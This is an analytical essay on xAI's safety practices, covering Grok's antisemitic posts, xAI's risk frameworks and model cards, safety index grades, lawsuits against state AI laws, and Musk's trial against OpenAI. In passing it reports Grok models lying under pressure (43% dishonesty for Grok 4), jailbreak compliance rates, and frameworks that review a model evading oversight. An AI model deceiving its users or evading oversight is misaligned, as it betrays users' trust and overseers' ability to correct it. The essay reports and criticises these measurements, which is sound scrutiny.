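In July 2025, the month of Grok 4's release, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. In its post-mortem, xAI blamed the chatbot's instructions, including one telling it not to be afraid of causing offence. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a sceptical response from Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change of instructions could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If Bicking is right, the instructions triggered the messages, but xAI's training had left the model unusually susceptible to such instructions.

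A scandal over sexualised images made with Grok followed around January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) said the images and the antisemitic posts had overshadowed xAI's technical progress. In May, SpaceX warned investors of regulatory risks from Grok and new AI laws, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

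Both episodes are relevant to how xAI managed risk, though neither was a catastrophe of the kind Musk warns about. In its frameworks, the company presented Grok's presence on X as a safeguard because the public could see the chatbot's answers and staff could react quickly. The antisemitic posts show the weakness of that approach, since people discovered the problem only when Grok was already posting. xAI's numerical release conditions, which covered weapons questions and honesty under pressure, would not have caught either failure.

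### New laws and missing numbers

xAI revised its framework on 30 December 2025 and stated that the new version complied with SB 53. It kept both numerical limits and added periodic audits by its own risk owners. It also undertook to review catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before using a model widely inside the company.

After the merger with SpaceX, the AI unit kept publishing under the xAI name for a time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated April, reused the refusal test the unit had designed for Grok 4. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), issued on 30 June, borrowed much of its structure from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

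The June framework is broader than its predecessors. It requires the company to judge a model's risks "acceptable" before developing, selling or using it, and to carry out a full assessment at least once a year. But it drops the two numerical limits. Outsiders could catch xAI breaking its rule in 2025 because the rule contained a number, but they would find it much harder to show that the company had misjudged which risks were acceptable.

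A few days later the unit released Grok 4.5, again without a model card, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* came out afterwards. The release came a year after the complaints about Grok 4, so inexperience is no longer a good excuse for the delay.

The next card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), was much better. Dated 12 August, the day of the release, it covers jailbreaks, child safety, self-harm and weapons, and often compares the results with those of Grok 4.5. Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 0.04% of standard jailbreak attempts, but did worse than Grok 4.5 on another set of attacks, at 3.9% against 1.5%. On the company's own hacking test, it complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline requests, compared with 22.8% to 35.7% for the three rival models. The company also gave outside evaluators a version without safeguards,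 and says they confirmed its findings on hacking ability.

According to the card, the model's dangerous knowledge is below the "safety thresholds" in the June framework, but that framework contains no numerical thresholds. The table compares the example limits in the 2025 draft with the scores of two later models.

| Test | Example limit, February 2025 | Grok 4 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% | 67.4% |
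| WMDP-Bio (biological weapons knowledge) | 65% | 87% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hacking knowledge) | 50% | 79% | 90.1% |

The company removed the safeguards before testing, and the draft was ambiguous about whether its limits applied with safeguards in place, so these scores don't prove that either model was unsafe. But the company doesn't say what score would have been too high, and readers need to know that to interpret a virology score three times the expert average.

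Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate of 1.9% is not comparable to Grok 4's 43%, because the newer test no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. That correction is reasonable, as the woolly mammoth example suggests, but it means the two figures don't show how much more honest Grok has become.

### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares xAI with other developers. Independent experts grade each company using public material and the company's answers to a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies completed the survey for the winter 2025 edition. The grades cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Scores follow the American grade scale, on which a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1.

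The 2024 grades below come from the United Nations University (UNU) and a forum post, *Future of Life Institute "AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024"*. The later grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

| Edition | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | D- | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower |
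| Winter 2025 | D (1.17) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| Summer 2026 | F (0.65) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

xAI ranked fourth of eight companies in winter 2025 and seventh of nine in summer 2026. It lost ground in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, and it failed on current harms both times. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest developers had generally weakened their commitments. That explains little of xAI's fall, since it lost 0.52 points while none of the three leaders lost more than 0.07.

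Musk was an early funder of the institute, so one might expect any bias to favour him, but it still gave xAI a failing grade. The institute campaigns for regulation, which could lead it to grade harshly, but that would affect every company. A stronger objection is that the index rewards documentation, and a company with few published policies might still build safe models, though Grok's record gives little support to that defence. The summer edition came out in July 2026, too early to take account of the fuller Grok 4.6 card.

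### Youth, improvement and truth-seeking

xAI's defenders can point out that it was a young company trying to catch up. AI Lab Watch observed that it had only a few safety staff, which may explain why its first framework was thin and late. But small safety teams are partly a choice, and xAI was spending billions on computing. Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment gives weak grounds for expecting companies that are behind to cut corners, yet most of the corners xAI cut would have saved it almost no time.

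The claim that xAI improved is stronger. In eighteen months it moved from placeholder limits to working filters, and from releasing Grok 4 without a model card to publishing a detailed one for Grok 4.6. Some of this came before SB 53 became law, so legal pressure in California cannot explain all of it. But the August 2025 documents followed loud public criticism, and both later frameworks refer to legal requirements. This pattern fits a company responding to outside pressure better than one whose owner is pushing for safety from within.

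Musk also has a different idea of what makes AI safe. He has argued that a curious AI would value humanity, and xAI's stated aim is to build AI that is "maximally truth-seeking". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he used this description for Grok 4.5 when comparing it with its competitors. Training models to tell unwelcome truths might reduce the risk of deception, which is one of the traits that could make an advanced AI hard to control.

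But if truth-seeking is Musk's main safety measure, xAI should have set its strictest standards for honesty. Its limit allowed models to lie almost half the time on its chosen test, and it then released two models that exceeded that limit. xAI also tests for political bias, meaning whether a model treats opposing sides of an issue differently. That score rose from 0.36 for Grok 4 to 0.79 for Grok 4 Fast, where 1 is the worst possible score. Musk may sincerely believe that truth-seeking makes AI safer, but his company did not enforce it in 2025.

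### No known delay for safety

xAI is not known to have delayed a model, withheld one or given up a major capability because of safety concerns. Its weapons filters restrict what users can do with Grok, but they did not slow development. When Grok 4.6 came out, the company said it would add the model to its consumer apps "at a later date". It gave no safety reason, and it was already selling the model to businesses and programmers.

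Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, nine days after the call to slow frontier development that Musk backed. Grok 4.7 had new safeguards, and the company reported record results at blocking malicious biology and hacking requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

Models of an AI race partly excuse Musk for not slowing down alone, but they don't excuse releasing Grok 4 without publishing its test results or leaving an honesty instruction out of Grok 4 Fast.

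## Musk and xAI on state AI laws after SB 1047

When Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, he accepted that a state could regulate his own company to prevent a catastrophe. Over the next two years, California and New York passed milder laws against the same dangers, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the European Union asked developers to sign a code of practice. Musk and xAI mostly stayed silent on the American measures, and xAI signed only part of the European code. In December 2025, xAI began suing states over AI laws, though not over the ones aimed at catastrophes.

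### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. The new law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Its main duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. xAI met both conditions by 2026, since Grok 3 had passed the computing threshold and the company's 2025 revenue, including X, was several times the revenue threshold.

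These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they apply recognised safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and protects employees who disclose serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

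SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements that developers hold back a dangerous model and hire an independent auditor. Its penalties are also far smaller than those xAI could have faced under SB 1047. Musk would therefore have risked less by supporting SB 53 than he did by supporting SB 1047.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, ended up close to California's SB 53. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December after negotiating amendments with its sponsors. It requires the largest developers to write safety protocols for severe risks (the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). Developers that fail to report or make false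 statements face penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, according to the compliance firm Global Relay. Fees from developers will fund a new state office to enforce the law.

The Future of Life Institute compared companies' positions on such measures in November 2025. The table also includes a later report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act.

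| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it | Supported it | Opposed it in 2025, but later said federal rules would be better than a patchwork |
| OpenAI | No stance on the bill, but asked California to align with federal and global rules | Supported it | Supported it |
| Google | An industry group representing it was opposed | An industry group with ties to it was opposed | Called for federal leadership on some issues |
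| Meta | No public stance | Opposed it through industry groups | Supported it |
| xAI | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

xAI was the only one of the five with no recorded position on any of the three. The institute could have missed something, because it also listed no xAI position on the EU's AI Act, although xAI had posted one on X in July. But an endorsement from Musk would have made the news, as it did in 2024, and neither he nor xAI appears to have backed either law.

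Musk's quarrel with Newsom and Wiener doesn't explain his silence on SB 53 well, since he supported Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, during that quarrel. He may have thought that SB 53 didn't need his help, or that it was too weak to matter. A less flattering possibility is that he lost interest in regulation as xAI caught up, as strategic slowing predicts. But silence is weak evidence for any motive, and OpenAI and Meta were also silent on SB 53.

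Musk's feud with OpenAI explains this period least well. OpenAI had written to Newsom warning that state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", which gave Musk an easy opportunity to present himself as the more responsible developer, but he doesn't seem to have taken it.

### The attempts to override state laws

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use this power to ban states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that they put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The ban failed in the Senate after Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn led the opposition, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).

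The budget bill's proposed ban on state AI laws would have stopped California from enforcing a law like SB 1047, so anyone who still wanted such a law had good reason to oppose the ban. Musk publicly attacked the bill in June 2025 for its effect on the deficit, but he does not appear to have said anything for or against the ban.

President Trump then tried to achieve much the same result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House published a proposed framework for such a law in March 2026.

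An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and states kept passing new AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. Federal preemption of state AI laws was still unsettled in December 2026, when a state legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate debated it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Musk still had no known position on it. xAI came closest to taking one in its lawsuit against Colorado, where its lawyers quoted the executive order with approval.

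### One chapter of the European code

xAI was more forthcoming in Europe. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and its code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are not. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

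On 31 July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the code's safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly" an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI did not respond when asked whether it would sign the other two chapters. The European Commission now lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone, and says the company must show by other means that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign any of it.

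xAI's choice is the clearest sign that the company distinguished between rules against catastrophe and other rules. It accepted the chapter that asks most of a frontier developer and rejected two that apply to every provider of general-purpose models. If xAI had simply wanted as little regulation as possible, it could have followed Meta.

Signing added little to xAI's obligations, however. The company already had legal duties to manage severe risks if it wanted to sell its most advanced models in Europe, and signing gave it a recognised way to meet them. It also signed only weeks after releasing Grok 4 without a model card. Its objection to the transparency chapter is hard to explain by the work involved, because the chapter's main tool is a form on which developers record information about their models.

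### The California suit over training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect on 1 January 2026.

xAI argued that the law violated three parts of the US Constitution. It claimed that California was forcing it to speak, which raised a First Amendment issue, and that the law was too vague to follow. It also claimed that the state was taking its trade secrets without paying for them. When it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending a law while a case proceeds, xAI said that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and "gut the AI industry" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026)).

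Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" and had not shown that it was likely to win. That is a serious weakness in a trade-secret case, because a company that would lose valuable secrets by publishing a summary should be able to explain what they are, at least privately to the judge.

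xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Two months later, several outside groups filed briefs in support of disclosure. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University argued that the public needs to know more about these systems and that large companies control access to the information. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet, so AB 2013 remains in force.

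AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophic risk. A list of datasets might help an author learn whether a company had used her books, but it would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Musk could therefore fear catastrophe and oppose this law without contradiction. The suit is also poor evidence of a strategy to slow rivals, since the law applies to leading and trailing companies alike.

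### The suit against Colorado

xAI's second suit had much greater political importance. Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulated AI systems that helped to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", a term that covered unlawful differences in how a system treated people and in how it affected them. They also had to disclose the risks of such discrimination. Each violation could cost $20,000. After a delay, the law was due to start on 30 June 2026.

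xAI sued on 9 April 2026. SpaceX had absorbed it two months earlier, but the AI unit still used its old legal name, X.AI LLC, in court. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its lawyers made four main arguments:

- **Free speech.** Developers make editorial choices when they select training data and write instructions for a model, so a state that makes xAI change Grok's answers is compelling it to speak.
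- **Interstate commerce.** xAI has no offices in Colorado, but the law covers any use of Grok that affects a Colorado resident, wherever xAI built or deployed the model.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination".
- **Equal protection.** The law exempts discrimination intended to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, and so favours some kinds of unequal treatment over others.

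The free-speech argument is hard to reconcile with xAI's description of Grok. The company's lawyers wrote that Grok answers "to only evidence and reason", but also that developers make value judgments at every stage of building a model. KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station, cited New York Times reporting that Musk had repeatedly intervened to make Grok's answers more right-wing. Such editorial choices may well deserve constitutional protection, but they make it harder to describe the case as a dispute between truth and ideology.

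xAI also warned the court that whoever controls the dominant models "can quietly alter what counts as 'truth'". This is a reasonable fear, and Musk has expressed versions of it since he helped found OpenAI. But it is also an argument for laws like AB 2013, since a summary of training data would help outsiders notice when a company had tilted a model. xAI does publish some of Grok's standing instructions, which is a real form of openness, though it chooses for itself what to reveal.

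The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April. This was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The department relied only on equal protection and did not take up xAI's argument about interstate commerce. It argued that the law pushed companies to discriminate by making them liable for unequal outcomes, and that the law's exemption for diversity allowed them to discriminate on purpose (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

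Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had called the law "really problematic" the year before and joined the other parties in asking the court to pause the case. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered him not to enforce the law, or any replacement that legislators passed that session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final regulations.

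Legislators then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses must tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, and must explain the AI's role if the result is unfavourable (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*). For the first three years, companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, noted that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had attacked, so some or all of xAI's claims may no longer matter. The law firm McDermott still expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law (*Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*).

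The case has barely moved since. Colorado was still holding a hearing on draft regulations on 26 October (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* listed no request for an injunction as of mid-November. Weiser has to finish the regulations by 1 January 2027. If he does, xAI must file by late that month. No court has yet decided whether any of xAI's arguments against Colorado are right.

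### A third suit, in Minnesota

In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to a picture of someone. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban covered too much lawful speech. On 4 September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the bill became law to sue. The judge also found no irreparable harm, but did not discuss whether the constitutional argument was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

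The Minnesota suit makes it harder to explain xAI's litigation as a defence of truth-seeking. Fake nude pictures have nothing to do with whether a chatbot answers honestly about race or politics, but they had already caused a scandal for Grok. xAI may have had a valid objection, since a law with a good purpose can be badly drafted. Still, the three suits have more to do with protecting Grok from regulation than with any one principle.

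### Whether Musk reversed himself

Musk's support for state AI regulation in 2024 does not necessarily contradict his attacks on it in 2026, because the laws had different purposes. SB 1047 was meant to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, while xAI's suits concern training data, discrimination and sexual images. CleanTechnica's *Has Musk Given Up On AI Regulation?* (2025), a critical commentary published before any of the suits, called his position fairly consistent in that he wanted rules against existential risk but not rules that he considered "woke".

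xAI's behaviour partly supports this defence. It signed the EU's safety chapter, says that it complies with SB 53, and does not appear to have challenged that law or the RAISE Act in court. That matters because SB 53 also forces companies to publish information, so xAI could have tried the free-speech argument it was already using against AB 2013.

xAI's lawyers quoted Colorado Governor Polis to show that even he had doubts about the state's AI act. When he signed it, he wrote that state regulation "in a patchwork across the country" can hamper innovation and deter competition. *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (Varghese, Baby and Stempel, 2026) attributed the statement to xAI. That attribution seems to help critics, because as the company's own view, the statement would count against SB 1047 as much as against Colorado's law.

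The correction weakens the charge but doesn't refute it. xAI's lawyers chose to use the quotation, and they added White House passages about the harm from a patchwork of state laws. In their own words, they accused Colorado of putting its political preferences ahead of "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance". That is an odd goal for Musk's company, given that he had asked all developers to pause, though lawyers often use whatever arguments might persuade a judge.

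xAI's argument about interstate commerce is more troubling than the quotation. SB 1047 would also have applied to developers outside the state that passed it. If courts accept that a state may not regulate AI development outside its borders, they could strike down much of a law like SB 1047. They could also weaken the RAISE Act, since the leading American developers are based in California. xAI could have attacked Colorado's rules on discrimination without this argument, as the Justice Department did. By including it, xAI put at risk the kind of law that Musk had said California should probably pass.

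As far as these cases show, Musk did not change his view of catastrophic risk, but he no longer did anything in the United States to support binding rules against it. The company paid for three lawsuits over other AI laws, while Musk did not even post in favour of SB 53. If he was still sincerely concerned, the issue had become a low priority for him.

### The pull of Washington

Musk's ties to Trump are another possible explanation. He worked on cutting federal spending for the administration in early 2025, and SpaceX depends heavily on government contracts. By 2026, supporting a California safety law would have meant opposing a president who wanted states to stop regulating AI. Vice President J.D. Vance had made the issue openly partisan by arguing that overriding state laws would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

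The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Musk had already endorsed Trump when he backed SB 1047, though Trump had not yet made state AI laws a target. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the ten-year ban, Musk and Trump were publicly insulting each other. Musk had little goodwill with Trump left to protect and was already attacking the bill that contained the ban, but he did not defend the states' right to regulate AI. He may have hoped for the reconciliation that came later, but fear of offending Trump is at best a partial explanation for his silence.

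Politics explains the Colorado suit better, because Musk and the administration wanted the same thing. Trump had singled out Colorado's law in his December order, xAI cited that order four months later, and the Justice Department joined the case within fifteen days. But Musk had been complaining about politically correct chatbots since 2023, before he endorsed Trump, so the administration gave xAI a powerful ally in a fight he already wanted. The administration continued that fight in July 2026 with a proposal against ideological state laws that named Colorado's act, even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

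## The feud with OpenAI as the 2026 trial showed it

While Musk seems to have said nothing about SB 53, he and his companies were fighting OpenAI in several courts. The main case went to trial in April and May 2026, and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath about the pause letter, his fear of AI and his plans for xAI. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on his motives, but the testimony helps test the third explanation, that he wanted to hurt OpenAI in particular.

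### Two lawsuits in 2024

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He claimed that OpenAI's founding documents and a 2015 email exchange formed a contract requiring the company to publish its latest technology and not to license it to Microsoft. He withdrew the suit on 11 June, less than 24 hours before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and gave no explanation, according to OpenAI's later counterclaims. Fortune (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he had dropped the suit after a friendly chat with Altman around a firepit at a conference in Montana.

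These accounts suggest different motives. If the chat changed Musk's mind, the quarrel was personal enough for a little goodwill to interrupt it, whereas fear of losing at the hearing would have been an ordinary legal calculation. Any reconciliation ended by August, when he sued again, this time in federal court.

In November Musk added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. In the new complaint, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of betraying a charity and neglecting safety. They also accused OpenAI and Microsoft of making investors promise not to fund competitors such as xAI, which made the case openly about xAI's commercial interests as well as OpenAI's mission.

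### The $97.4 billion bid

Musk also asked the judge for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from restructuring. On 10 February 2025, his lawyer sent OpenAI's board a $97.375 billion offer from a group of bidders that included xAI for the assets of the nonprofit that controls the company. The bidders set a deadline of 10 May, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*, but the board unanimously rejected the offer within days. The judge refused the emergency order in March.

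The bid could hurt OpenAI even if it failed. OpenAI planned to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company and give the nonprofit shares in exchange for its existing interest, which therefore had to be valued. A public offer of $97.4 billion made a lower valuation hard to justify, and a larger stake for the nonprofit would leave less for investors. Many observers thought the bid was meant to raise this price, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI if it gives up* (2025). Altman said Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down" (Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Asked Mark Zuckerberg to Join OpenAI Buying Bid*).

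Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. That offer is consistent with a sincere belief in nonprofit control, but it would also have served a competitor's interests. OpenAI's investors had made some of their funding conditional on a simpler structure, so giving up the plan could have lost OpenAI that money.

Musk's approach to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is harder to explain on principle. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI told the court Musk had contacted Zuckerberg about possible financing for the bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. Musk was arguing in court that OpenAI should not serve private profit, yet he was prepared to buy its assets with help from one of the world's most profitable companies. His motive may have been commercial, since xAI and Meta both trailed OpenAI, or he may have disliked OpenAI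 enough to accept another competitor as a partner.

OpenAI called the bid a sham. It said that the letter contained no evidence of financing, that one investor, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million, and that the $97.4 billion price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a novel by Iain Banks. The price may have been a joke, but it was not absurd. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* puts the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. OpenAI had become more valuable after the bid, so this doesn't show that Musk offered too little, but it suggests that his price was a plausible opening offer.

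### The pause letter in OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI on 9 April 2025. It alleged that Musk had run a campaign to "take down OpenAI" since 2023, and that the pause letter was an early part of it. According to OpenAI, Musk secretly created xAI in March 2023 and days later "noisily supported" a moratorium on anything more advanced than GPT-4. OpenAI said the effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

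This is an allegation by OpenAI, which was suing Musk and competing with him. The dates are right, but the claim about the moratorium's effect is doubtful, since Altman had said that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some time. OpenAI was also wrong to treat the letter as part of Musk's own campaign without mentioning that others wrote it and thousands signed it.

OpenAI's next allegation would be more damaging if true. It said that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI, presenting Musk as a worried former donor and director, and warned that OpenAI would "regret this conversation" when it tried to restrict their use. A former donor might reasonably want to know what had become of his money, but Musk was also recruiting researchers for a competitor. OpenAI says he did so in secret, which is probably an exaggeration, since the press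 was reporting on his new company by mid-April.

OpenAI also alleged that in January 2025 Musk privately urged investors not to fund Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank. Proof of those conversations would be stronger evidence than the letter that Musk tried to slow a competitor for strategic reasons, because persuading investors to withhold money from one company would slow only that company and would do nothing to make AI safer.

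OpenAI brought two legal claims, for unfair competition and for interference with its business relationships, and based both on the bid. It used the letter only to show a pattern of behaviour that might continue unless the court issued an injunction, so it could win both without any court deciding why Musk signed.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims in August 2025. Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) explains that Musk's publicity for his bid for OpenAI was too far removed from the court case to get the legal protection that covers litigation. The judge found the allegations legally sufficient to proceed (Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*), which means only that OpenAI would have a case if it could prove them. The counterclaims were not part of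 the 2026 trial and were still pending when the verdict came, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. No court appears to have decided since then whether they are true.

### A verdict about dates

In January 2026, the judge sent only three of Musk's dozens of claims to trial. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use his $38 million in donations for their intended purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted as much as $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The money would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to Musk (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

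The trial began in Oakland on 27 April. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought the first two claims too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to disagree, but she adopted the finding at once and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed with them. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

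The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not consider OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence that Musk deserved no remedy because he had behaved badly in trying to hire away its staff for a rival AI business. A ruling on that defence would have come closer to addressing his motives. Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and would appeal. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

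The finding about dates is also awkward for Musk because it raises the question of why he waited until 2024, when he owned a competitor, if he had reason to sue years earlier. He said that he recognised the breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Microsoft's lawyer then showed him his 24 September 2020 post saying that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that Altman had reassured him afterwards (Piedmont Exedra).

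That post hurt Musk's legal case, but it also shows that he did not invent the complaint to help xAI, because he wrote it two and a half years before he founded the company. It does not rule out a commercial motive, since he already had some commercial interest in AI, having left OpenAI to pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

### What Musk said about the letter

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk why he had not disclosed his new AI company when he signed the pause letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. The exchange comes from The Verge's live court coverage, which techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* reproduces. According to that coverage, Musk signed the letter before the company was incorporated, but Nevada's records show that the company was incorporated first.

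Musk had given a fuller answer in a sworn deposition before the trial. He said that signing had seemed like a good idea, that many others had signed, and that he wanted developers to prioritise safety. According to Bizz Buzz, he then attacked OpenAI's record, saying that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" but that people apparently had because of ChatGPT.

Neither answer explains why he left out his company, which readers would have wanted to know about whether or not the letter was binding. His description of the letter makes it weaker evidence of any motive, as does his remark in Paris that he had not expected anyone to agree to a pause.

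### The "paladin of safety"

Musk presented himself at the trial as a long-standing advocate of AI safety. He said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that the only way to keep it from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). He also accused Altman of endangering the world by racing towards powerful AI (Semafor's *Musk condemns Altman for speeding towards powerful AI* (2026)).

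Savitt disputed that Musk was "the paladin of safety and regulation". He asked whether anyone else had said that the Obama meeting was about AI safety, and he implied that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. The question about the meeting hardly matters, because Musk's warnings at MIT in 2014 and to the governors in 2017 are on the public record. The implication is partly wrong, because Musk was co-chair of OpenAI when he asked the governors to regulate AI and owned xAI when he endorsed SB 1047.

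When Savitt asked Musk whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, Musk said he didn't know off the top of his head, according to techyes' *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up*. He could have cited his post endorsing SB 1047, which was less than two years old and was his best answer. He may have been wary of a hostile lawyer's question. But if he could not remember the post, he probably did not consider it an important sacrifice.

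Other testimony also cast doubt on Musk's concern for AI safety. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI calls its own equivalents model cards. OpenAI's lawyers also said that he had called a safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting for warning him that racing to build AGI could be unsafe. Musk said that he might have used the word, and that harsh language sometimes gets people "out of their comfort zone" (The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*).

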